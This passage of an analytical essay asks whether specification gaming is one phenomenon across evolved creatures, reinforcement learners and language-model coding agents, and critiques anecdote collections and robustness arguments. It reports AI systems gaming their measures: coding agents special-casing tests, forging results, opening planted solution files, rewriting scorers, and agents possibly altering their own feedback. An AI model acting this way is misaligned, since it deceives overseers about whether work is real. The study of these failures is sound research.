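Kim accepts some categories that can be divided. Emeralds are either African or non-African, but we expect them to be alike in the ways that matter, so African emeralds provide evidence about the rest. He argues that pain is more like jade if different creatures produce it in very different ways. A law about human pain might not hold for Martians, so there could be separate theories of human and Martian pain, but no single theory of pain. McClamrock rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*.

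Specification gaming by Sims's towers and by coding agents may be one kind of thing, like African and non-African emeralds, or two, like jadeite and nephrite. The answer could differ from one generalization to another. For example, we might learn from the towers that patching one loophole often leaves others, without learning anything about how a language model responds to a warning.

Differences in mechanism may not settle whether specification gaming is one kind of thing or several. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, explores limits on splitting a kind wherever its mechanisms differ, using cases from cognitive neuroscience such as the division of memory into declarative memory (for facts and events) and procedural memory (for skills). His *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) adds that convention unavoidably plays a part in deciding whether two mechanisms are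 of the same type.

Whether we should say two optimizers share a mechanism depends on what we want to predict. For example, OpenAI's evolution strategy and a policy gradient both estimate a gradient, but the evolution strategy adds noise to the parameters and the policy gradient adds it to the actions.

### Which generalizations carry over

**Exploits return after partial repair.** The search found a new exploit after Krčah changed his measure of jumping, after Ofria randomised his test inputs, and after Sakana AI began rewarding agents for not faking test results. This is partly true by definition, because a partial repair leaves other exploits available, but the search still had to find them.

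That doesn't always happen. GenProg produced no patches once Qi and colleagues had added enough tests. The tests presumably still had gaps, but GenProg couldn't find a program that exploited them. So the generalization holds only if the optimizer can reach one of the remaining exploits.

Optimizers tend to game weak verifiers. This applies to four repair tools with different search methods, to reinforcement learning, to coding agents and to Chicago's schools. One exception is the conciseness reward, which accepted nonsense, although none of the runs tuned with evolution strategies learned to produce it. Fodor notes that the laws of sciences such as economics typically have exceptions too.

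Kim's objection suggests a harder test, which is to predict the behavior of one type of optimizer from evidence about another. Qi and colleagues' study of repair tools was a better guide to whether the problem would recur than to the form it would take. Someone who read it in 2015 could have correctly predicted that future coding systems would also pass weak tests without fixing the bug. But a prediction that most false repairs would simply delete code would have been a poor guide to language models, which also special-case the tests, copy leaked fixes and forge results.

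**The response to instructions doesn't carry over from one system to another.** A direct order stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from using the planted solution. Experiments with simulated creatures could not have predicted this, because the creatures can't take instructions. Even among language models, one model's response doesn't reliably predict another's. The same general warning lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's exploit rate but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

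Gaming can spread between a language model's tasks, but not between GenProg's separate repairs. Where it does spread, the cause can differ. A GRPO-tuned model would give its nonsense answers to other questions because training had changed its parameters, whereas a coding agent can copy a teammate's trick without any change to its parameters.

### One kind with subtypes

The case for treating specification gaming as one phenomenon is that some generalizations carry over between evolution, reinforcement learning and language models, and some mathematical results apply to any search method. Dharna and colleagues similarly describe surprising creativity as a broad characteristic of complex learning-based systems, not just a quirk of evolution. The designer of a new optimizer would be foolish to ignore this history just because the new system works differently.

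However, the lessons that carry over are fairly general. A designer can learn from them to expect exploits and to check whether high scores are real, but can't use them to predict how often exploits will occur, what form they will take or whether a warning will help. These are often the most pressing questions, and the answers depend on the mechanism. That is the best reason to treat specification gaming as several kinds, each with its own theory, as Kim recommends for pain.

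Treating specification gaming as a functional kind with subtypes accounts for both sets of evidence. A fly's compound eye and a human eye have very different structures, but both gather light, and a smaller opening lets less light into any eye. But a cataract operation depends on the structure of the human eye and would be useless for a fly. Similarly, the expectation that optimizers will exploit weak verifiers follows from what they all do, which is search for high scores, while the effect of an instruction depends on whether a particular optimizer can understand it.

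This position is weaker than the strongest one-phenomenon reading, so it is consistent with the conciseness and robot experiments. It is also consistent with Kim's argument, because it doesn't treat evidence about one subtype as evidence about all of them.

The subtypes are harder to settle. Some researchers separate tampering with the process that produces the reward from earning an undeserved reward without tampering. Skalse and colleagues consider this distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other unwanted behaviour. The distinction also depends on where the flaw lies, so it would group the GenProg program that deleted the answer files with an agent that deliberately rewrote its scorer, even though an instruction not to tamper might stop the agent but couldn't affect GenProg.

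Asking how an exploit arises seems a better way to predict what will stop it. An exploit can arise through blind variation and selection, learning from reward, or a decision by something that understands the task. A single system can belong to more than one of these subtypes. For example, a coding agent might develop a habit of searching project histories because it was rewarded for this in training, then decide during a task whether to use what it finds.

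## What collections of anecdotes can and cannot show

Many of the best-known examples of specification gaming come from two collections. Lehman and colleagues gathered stories about digital evolution, and Victoria Krakovna keeps a public list that covers all kinds of AI systems. Both are good sources of examples, but neither can show how often gaming happens or whether one kind of optimizer does it more often than another.

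### How the stories got in

Lehman and colleagues used digital-evolution mailing lists to ask for stories. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Anyone whose story they chose became a co-author, so people had a reason to send in good ones. The organisers sorted the stories into four groups. Two of these, misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs, concern gaming. The other two are solutions that exceeded expectations and solutions that resembled biology.

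Krakovna started her list in April 2018 with about 30 examples, mostly from earlier lists. The public can submit more through an online form, and she checks whether each one fits the definition. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of the list, has 62 entries, the most recent from 2021, and the live list may have grown since. Judging by the descriptions, 25 entries involve evolution, 29 involve reinforcement learning, and eight involve something else or don't make the method clear.

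The two collections aren't independent, because 14 of the 25 evolutionary entries credit Lehman and colleagues. For example, both collections include the same report of Sims's falling towers.

The entries also group cases inconsistently. Sims's 1994 creatures account for three entries and the Q*bert players for two, while four separate exploits from the hide-and-seek study share one. The quality of the evidence varies too. Most entries cite a paper, but one cites a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that had no rear bumper sensors and learned to drive backwards. Another relies on a forum comment about an image classifier that inferred the labels from the files' locations on the hard drive.

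Some entries probably don't belong on the list. Thompson's evolved circuit is there, although it told the two tones apart, which is what he wanted. The list also includes Eurisko, a program that won a war-game tournament two years running by designing fleets that exploited loopholes in the rules. Eurisko's designer presumably wanted to win, though the organisers may not have wanted such fleets.

### The missing denominator

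The collections can't give an exploit rate, because nobody recorded the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Suppose all 90 submissions to Lehman and colleagues had been cases of gaming, each from a different experiment. The same published collection could have resulted whether the people on the mailing lists had run 300 experiments between them, a rate of 30%, or 30,000, a rate of 0.3%.

Knowing the number of experiments wouldn't be enough either, because researchers don't report every exploit. If $N$ is the number of experiments, $g$ the share with gaming, and $r$ the share of those cases that somebody notices and submits, then

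$$\text{submissions} = N \times g \times r.$$

The 0.3% figure assumes that $r$ is 1. If researchers noticed and submitted only one case in 100, the same 90 submissions from 30,000 experiments would imply 9,000 cases, and the rate would again be 30%.

Lehman and colleagues say that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended. They may well be right, but how many experiments produce a surprise is a separate question. They also say that the diversity of their stories shows how common such results are. That doesn't follow, because a large field can produce 32 very different stories even if each researcher sees only one such result in a career.

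The 25 evolutionary entries nearly match the 29 from reinforcement learning, largely because Lehman and colleagues went looking for evolutionary stories. Without the entries that credit them, evolution has only 11. The similar totals therefore don't show that evolutionary and reinforcement learning systems game their specifications about equally often.

The problem is even clearer for language models, which have only one entry on the list. In that 2019 case, a coding mistake reversed the reward and the model learned to write obscene text. Anyone who used the entries to estimate frequency would conclude that language models almost never game their specifications.

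### Which stories survive

People submit stories that are surprising, so ordinary exploits are likely to be missing. The list has two entries about GenProg, one about a program that returned an empty list and one about a program that deleted the answer files. The much more common patches that simply deleted code are less funny and aren't on the list. A developer who relied on the list would watch for deleted answer files, even though a patch is more likely to delete a feature.

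Other exploits go unreported because somebody fixes them and moves on. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers often see an exploit as a frustrating distraction, and that surprise is too subjective to fit easily into a scientific paper. In the video game NERO, for example, robots that were supposed to walk around walls evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls instead. The developers closed the loophole, so people who played the 2005 release never saw it. Leaving out such cases makes specification gaming look rarer than it is, and choosing stories for their surprise makes it look more exotic.

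Collections of anecdotes also omit exploits that nobody noticed. Marc Schoenauer evolved models of underground rock layers to match the echoes of controlled explosions, and the models scored very highly on a standard geological criterion. An expert then looked at the layouts and said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them. If no expert had looked, the experiment would have counted as a success.

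The stories also change as people retell them. When Lehman and colleagues describe the food experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, they mention a mushroom only as an example of a poisonous item. Krakovna's list correctly reports that the networks relied on food and poison alternating, but it describes a different task, in which the networks classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous from images.

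An anecdote may also describe something that never happened. People have long told of a neural network that learned to spot tanks in photographs, until its makers discovered that it was detecting the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects versions going back to 1992. In some, the network told sunny days from cloudy ones. In another it used the angle of the shadows, and in another the two rolls of film had been developed differently. Branwen could find no original source and concludes that the story probably began as a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s.

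Branwen also found a newer story that had been distorted in retelling. Researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people could spot the flaw. A 2017 article described the network as having learned this by accident. The tank story isn't on Krakovna's list, but ten of the list's entries credit Branwen, whose page recommends using real examples instead of that story.

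Having a name for the phenomenon creates another bias. Krakovna's list gives people a definition, dozens of examples and a submission form, so they are likely to send in cases that resemble those already listed. One entry describes a reinforcement-learning agent that could redesign its own body, grew extremely long legs and fell forward to reach the goal. Its similarity to Sims's towers is weaker evidence than it seems that different optimizers find the same exploit, because nobody submits the agents that could have fallen over but learned to walk instead. A list of exploits would include Pagliuca and colleagues' robots that stood still to collect a survival bonus, but not the ones that walked despite the same bonus.

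### A key that reappeared

One entry on Krakovna's list, about the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, turned out to be a mistake, or at least a doubtful case. In the game, the player explores chambers and collects keys and other items. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (4 July 2018) announced an agent that had scored 74,500 points. The agent first trained from a point near the end of a recorded human game, then from earlier and earlier points as it improved. It beat the human's 71,500 points, mostly by picking up more diamonds.

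The agent also did something the human hadn't done. In the notes published with the code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the researchers wrote that it had learned to make a key reappear by exploiting "a flaw in the emulator", the program that imitates the old Atari console. That would be a clear exploit, and Krakovna's list describes it in almost the same words.

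By December, the researchers had a different explanation. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) call the returning key a feature of the game that they hadn't known about. The key comes back after enough time has passed, and the agent used it to take a different route from the demonstration's. If so, the game was working properly and the agent was playing it well, so the behavior was surprising but not specification gaming.

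The copy of the list still describes the case as the emulator's fault, but a note adds that the key may be an intentional feature and links to a forum discussion. This is a sensible way to handle a disputed case, though people retelling it could easily leave the note out. Checking the original source wouldn't have prevented the mistake in July 2018, because the mistake came from that source.

Even if the key had been an exploit, the entry would be little evidence of how often exploits occur. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and Salimans and Chen say they therefore could not measure how consistent the results were from run to run.

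### What the lists do establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that an exploit is possible, and most of the entries are much better documented than the tank story. Biases such as selecting for surprise don't change this. Sims's creatures, for example, did fall over, and he had to change his experiment.

The lists also show how varied exploits are. Krakovna has found this useful in arguments, because people who hear about one exploit tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole. That reply is harder to believe after reading 50 examples, each with a different loophole that looks obvious only in hindsight.

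The most practical use of the lists is to suggest where to look. Some flaws turn up again and again in unrelated projects:

- **Learned rewards.** In six entries, the reward came from human judgements or from a classifier trained on examples, and the agent fooled it. In Pong, for instance, an agent bounced the ball back and forth to fool the program that predicted its reward.
- **Ways to avoid losing.** A program paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose, and an agent playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of level 1 so that it couldn't lose in level 2.
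- **Crashes that count as wins or draws.** Besides the five-in-a-row player that made its opponents run out of memory, several evolved players of a strategy game found ways to crash it, because selection was more likely to remove them if they lost.

A designer doesn't need to know how common these are to check for all of them before starting a run, as AlphaEvolve's critique agent does with its own list.

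### What a proper count needs

To measure an exploit rate, researchers have to define the set of runs before they know what happened in them. The set could be every run a laboratory starts in a given month, including the ones it abandons. Researchers also have to decide whether to count runs, attempts or whole projects, since one project can involve thousands of runs.

To count cases of gaming properly, researchers need a fixed criterion that they apply to results that look fine as well as to strange ones. Krakovna's list uses the definition from Krakovna and colleagues, but people apply it only to behaviour that has already caught somebody's attention. Researchers would also need to inspect a random sample of ordinary-looking successes, because a good exploit often looks like an ordinary success.

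Finally, they have to report the runs with no gaming, which are informative even if there are no others. If none of $n$ independent runs involves gaming, the true rate is probably below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. When Roth and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol not to read the folder containing the solution, it obeyed in all 88 runs. That is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.3% on similar tasks, whereas an anecdote about a model that obeyed would put no limit on the rate.

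By these standards, Roth and colleagues' benchmark is much better than a list of anecdotes. They ran five models on 89 tasks with five versions of the prompt, for a total of 2,225 runs. They used file-monitoring software to apply the same criterion to every run, and they included results of zero in what they published. Under 2% of runs failed to finish, and they retried these and excluded only those that failed again.

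But they planted the exploit themselves. They even chose a revised set of tasks partly because it had fewer accidental weaknesses. Their rates therefore estimate how often an agent uses a particular exploit when it is available. To get the rate in ordinary work, we would also have to know how often such an exploit is available:

$$\text{overall rate} = \text{share of tasks with the exploit} \times \text{rate of use when it is there}.$$

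When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. If one ordinary task in 100 contained an accessible solution like this, and the agent behaved the same way, the overall rate for this exploit would be about 0.3%. If one in five did, it would be about 7%. Like a collection of anecdotes, this experiment can't establish the overall rate, because nobody knows what share of ordinary tasks contain an exploit within the agent's reach.

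Thaman's benchmark comes closer to a proper count because it relies on ordinary weaknesses in the tasks and their grading. But it was built to study reward hacking, so its tasks aren't a random sample of programming work. Of the studies of gaming that nobody planted, Jacob and Levitt's probably comes nearest, because they applied the same test to every classroom in the grades they studied and included the honest ones in the total.

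No similar study exists for the simulated creatures, though one would now be fairly cheap to do. Researchers could take all the fitness functions published at one conference, run each of them 100 times, and have people watch the winner of every run without seeing its score. They would have to use each function as it was before anyone repaired it, and authors seldom publish that version.

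## What the recurrence says about AI built on other principles

Researchers may one day replace deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind today's language models, with something quite different. There is a simple argument for expecting the replacement to game its specifications too. Evolution and language models search in very different ways, and both have gamed their measures, so the cause of gaming can't be peculiar to either of them.

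### Who makes the forecast, and who doubts it

Krakovna and colleagues come close to this argument. Since they blame specification gaming on the specification and not the algorithm, a new algorithm alone shouldn't help. They also expect designers to leave more loopholes as tasks become too complex for them to consider every detail. For example, the designers of a traffic management system might never think about whether the routing software has security holes.

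But Krakovna and colleagues also ask whether someone could design an agent that corrects such false assumptions instead of exploiting them. If so, the forecast would be wrong about that agent, even if its specification were flawed.

Lehman and colleagues write that evolution "transcends the substrate in which it occurs", and suggest that surprise may be universal among complex evolving systems. They reason that evolution needs only copying, variation and differences in fitness, which a computer can supply as well as a cell can. They mention that biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory, selecting them by a convenient proxy for the property they want, often get molecules that score well on the proxy but lack the property. This supports the claim that specification gaming occurs in evolution whatever the material, but a successor to deep learning might not work by evolution at all.

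Gui, the clearest doubter, argues that coding models search for leaked answers because they were trained on tasks that leaked them, and that this is "not a sign of intelligence". On his account, a successor trained on sound tasks might never pick up the habit. But the models acquired it by optimizing an imperfect measure, so his account gives no reason to think a successor trained on leaky tasks would avoid it.

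Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tie gaming to a particular method, calling it a fundamental challenge arising from reinforcement learning for reasoning. However, the models they tested that predate this training already gamed some tasks, so the training can't be the only cause. Some of these earlier models made too little progress on the complicated tasks to game them, so gaming may have increased later partly because models became more capable.

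### What three families can show

Some made-up probabilities help show how strong the argument is. Suppose each family of optimizers has a 95% chance of gaming its measures if substrate independence is true, and a 60% chance on the rival view, where gaming depends on the particular optimizer. We then observe gaming in evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning and language models.

If the three observations are independent, the evidence favours substrate independence by

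$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.6}\right)^3 \approx 4.0,$$

or about 4 to 1. Independence here means that, whichever view is true, gaming in one family doesn't make gaming in another more likely. If the observations are fully dependent, so that one family's gaming guarantees the others', we have really made only one observation, and the ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6 to 1.

The table starts from even odds between the two views. The last column is the chance that a fourth family will game its measures, if the 95% and 60% figures also apply to it.

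| Evidence | Ratio | Probability of substrate independence | Forecast for a fourth family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 78% |
| Three fully dependent cases | 1.6 | 61% | 81% |
| A 50% chance that the cases are fully dependent, otherwise independent | 2.2 | 69% | 84% |
| Three independent cases | 4.0 | 80% | 88% |

The overlap between the old cases affects the forecast much less than it affects the probability of the theory, because under the rival view a new family is also more likely than not to game. The forecast is more sensitive to the chance of gaming that the rival view gives the successor. If that chance were only 20%, the forecast would be 80% with independent cases and 66% with fully dependent ones. So someone who doubts the forecast would do better to find a relevant difference in the successor than to argue about how far the old cases overlap.

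These ratios assume that we would have heard if a family had *not* gamed its measures. If researchers report only positive cases, the ratio approaches 1. Suppose they run 1,000 independent experiments on each family, and that gaming occurs in 30% of them if substrate independence is true and in 1% if it isn't. The chance of at least one case in a given family is above 99.99% either way, so we would learn almost nothing about which view is right from one report per family.

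### How independent are the cases?

Scientists often trust a result more when they reach it by several routes because, as *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (2014) explains, independent methods would be very unlikely to give the same wrong answer. The biologist Richard Levins applied this reasoning to mathematical models, all of which simplify, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Bycroft, *Going Outside the Model*, 2010).

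William Wimsatt, the philosopher who developed the idea, also warned that the routes may be less separate than they look. His example is group selection, in which natural selection favours some whole groups over others. Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter. But when Wade tested it on flour beetles, it had a strong effect. He then found five common assumptions in the models, all unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of them, so the models had agreed largely because they shared mistakes.

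*Derivational Robustness and Independence* points out that a result can hold across a whole family of models and still be false because they all share a false component. The reports of gaming are true, since the creatures really did fall over. But the systems that gamed could have shared features that caused the gaming, and a successor built on other principles might lack them.

In every case, people wrote the specification, and people tend to prefer measures that are short and easy to compute. Every system also had a score or test it could do well on, since otherwise nobody would have called its behaviour gaming.

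The families have also influenced one another. Developers train coding agents with reinforcement learning, so those agents aren't fully separate from the reinforcement learning cases. Language models are also trained on text about gaming and about people who cheat, and Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests that such text can help them learn exploits. Sims's creatures evolved without any training text, so the early evolutionary cases are at least free of that influence.

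This overlap weakens the general claim more than the forecast. If people's habits in writing specifications cause gaming, gaming isn't a property of optimization as such. But people will probably write the successor's specification too, in which case the forecast would still hold. The overlap matters to the forecast only if the successor differs in the feature that the old cases shared.

The logic-based repair tools that overfitted their tests use neither evolution nor neural networks. They are an existing example of AI built on other principles, and they had the expected problem, although people wrote their tests too.

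Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to Levins's method. According to *Robustness Analysis*, which defends the method, they consider it a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Agreement between models isn't an observation of the world, so the objection weakens the case for counting several theorems about gaming as separate evidence. It applies less to experiments. Lehman and colleagues argue that digital evolution is a real instance of evolution, not just a simulation of it, and GenProg likewise actually searched for patches.

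Orzack and Sober also concluded, as Bycroft reports, that robustness lacks a proper definition, and this complaint is harder to answer. Nobody has a good measure of how different two optimizers are, either. Even an evolution strategy and a policy gradient can turn out to be closely related.

### When more varied evidence doesn't help

It seems obvious that positive results from two independent instruments should support a hypothesis more than two positive results from one instrument. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show that this isn't always true. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable, with probability $r$, or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the facts are. When both reports concern the same fact, two instruments are better only if

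$$2(1-r)(1-a) < 1.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$, the left side is 1.12. Two positive reports then favour the fact by 11.7 to 1 if they come from one instrument, but by only 9.9 to 1 if they come from two. A useless instrument of this type would hardly ever give two positive reports, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works. With $a = 0.8$, a useless instrument would often give two positive reports, so separate instruments provide stronger evidence, at 2.4 to 1 compared with 1.7 to 1 for a single instrument.

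A collection of exploits is more like the second kind of instrument, because it will contain stories from nearly any large field. We can use the model to ask what one such collection adds when it reports gaming in $n$ families. Let $p$ and $q$ be the chances of gaming in each family under the two views, 0.95 and 0.6 as before. The evidence then favours substrate independence by

$$\frac{r\,p^n + (1-r)\,a^n}{r\,q^n + (1-r)\,a^n}.$$

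Suppose the collection has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that if it isn't, it reports gaming 95% of the time regardless. Three families then give a ratio of 1.6, compared with 4.0 if the collection were certain to be reliable. Adding more families can't raise the ratio above 2, because the reader can't tell whether the collection would have listed them anyway. Three separate sources, each with the same 50% chance of being reliable, would give a ratio of 1.8.

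Bovens and Hartmann also describe cases in which a second positive report about a different prediction *lowers* confidence in the hypothesis. This happens when the instrument is suspect and the predictions were unlikely even if the hypothesis was true, so a run of successes adds to the doubt about the instrument. It can't happen with the numbers above, because gaming was already more likely than not under each view.

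These results depend on how we model an unreliable source. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) treats such sources as systematically biased instead of random, which fits a list of exploits better. Variety then helps again, at least when complete independence is compared with complete dependence. Claveau and Grenier later found, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, that the thesis can fail however reliable the sources are likely to be. So a wider range of optimizers doesn't automatically strengthen the forecast. A careful count within one family of optimizers could add more than another striking example from a new family.

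### A forecast that depends on the design

Wimsatt's method also requires researchers to find the conditions under which a result holds and to explain the exceptions. Exceptions here include the evolution-strategy runs that never learned the nonsense answers. A forecast should therefore depend on what the successor is like, not just on the fact that it is a new optimizer.

An AI system built on other principles is likely to game its score if the score is fixed, the search is strong and verification is weak. For a single project, the chance of gaming is roughly the chance that the score has an exploitable flaw, times the chance that the search finds it, times the chance that nobody catches it or corrects the score. If these chances are 90%, 50% and 50%, the result is about 23%. If better checks cut the last one to 10%, the result is 4.5%. The calculation does not depend on the system being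 a neural network, although the type of optimizer may affect each probability.

Some designs might avoid gaming, but each of them leaves a problem behind.

A system with no explicit score has no specification to game, but it can still do things nobody wanted. In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray released short self-copying programs into Tierra, a virtual computer that deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. According to Lehman and colleagues, parasites evolved that had no copying code and ran their neighbours' instead, which made them shorter and faster to copy. Other programs then captured the parasites' processing time, and cheats took it from programs that cooperated. Ray had set no target and was hoping for an interesting ecology, so this wasn't specification gaming, but it would have disappointed anyone who wanted a peaceful population of cooperators.

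Even a system with a score can respond to pressures outside that score. Programs that were evolved to do a task often filled up with junk code. The junk didn't raise their scores, but it made random changes to their offspring less likely to hit anything important. Eventually the programs became so large that the search became extremely slow.

A system that learns by copying human demonstrations has less incentive to find unusual ways of getting a high score. The low exploit rate of DeepSeek-V3, which developers tuned mainly on example answers, is consistent with this. But an imitator will also copy any gaming in the examples, and it may follow the wrong example, as the sphere-visiting agent did. Developers who want a system to outperform its teachers will also be tempted to train it on a score too.

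Krakovna and colleagues say that people can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a learned reward by giving more feedback. People have to notice the exploit first, which they failed to do when the simulated hand only appeared to grasp its object. The agent also has to leave the feedback alone. Any specification is stored somewhere, on a computer or in somebody's head, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the real world could change it there. A successor that accepted correction would be safer than one with a fixed score, but whether it accepts correction must be established separately.

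### Occurrence, rate, form and remedy

"It will game its specifications" could mean only that gaming will happen at least once, which is a very weak claim. If 100 independent projects each have a 4.5% chance of gaming, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will show it. The forecast can therefore be nearly certain to come true even if most projects never have the problem.

How often a system will game is much harder to forecast than whether it will. All the frontier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, so anyone who had predicted that each model would game would have been right. But Grok 4 gamed the most and the two Claude models the least, and no one could have predicted that order from the general argument for substrate independence. A successor's rate will depend on training and tasks that don't exist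 yet.

How a system games its score depends on what it can do, so a successor with new abilities would have new ways to game its score, and designers can prepare only for the flaws they already know about.

The same remedy can vary in effect even within one family of systems. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each task, gaming almost disappeared in the sales task but fell only a little in the coding tasks. They expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where developers won't know every exploit in advance. Relying on instructions for a successor would be rash before anyone has tested how it responds to them. Better measures and independent checks are safer because they can work even on a system that understands nothing.

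When a successor appears, developers could test the forecast by giving the new system ten old tasks with known flaws, such as Krčah's first measure of jumping. They would write down their predictions first and publish the result whatever it was. If the same probabilities of 95% and 60% applied to each task and the tasks were independent, gaming in all ten would favour substrate independence by about 99 to 1, and gaming in only six would favour the rival view by about 260 to 1. Ten tasks given to one system wouldn't be fully independent, so the real ratios would be smaller. The test would still avoid the worst problem with the historical cases, because the developers would also report the tasks that the system didn't game.
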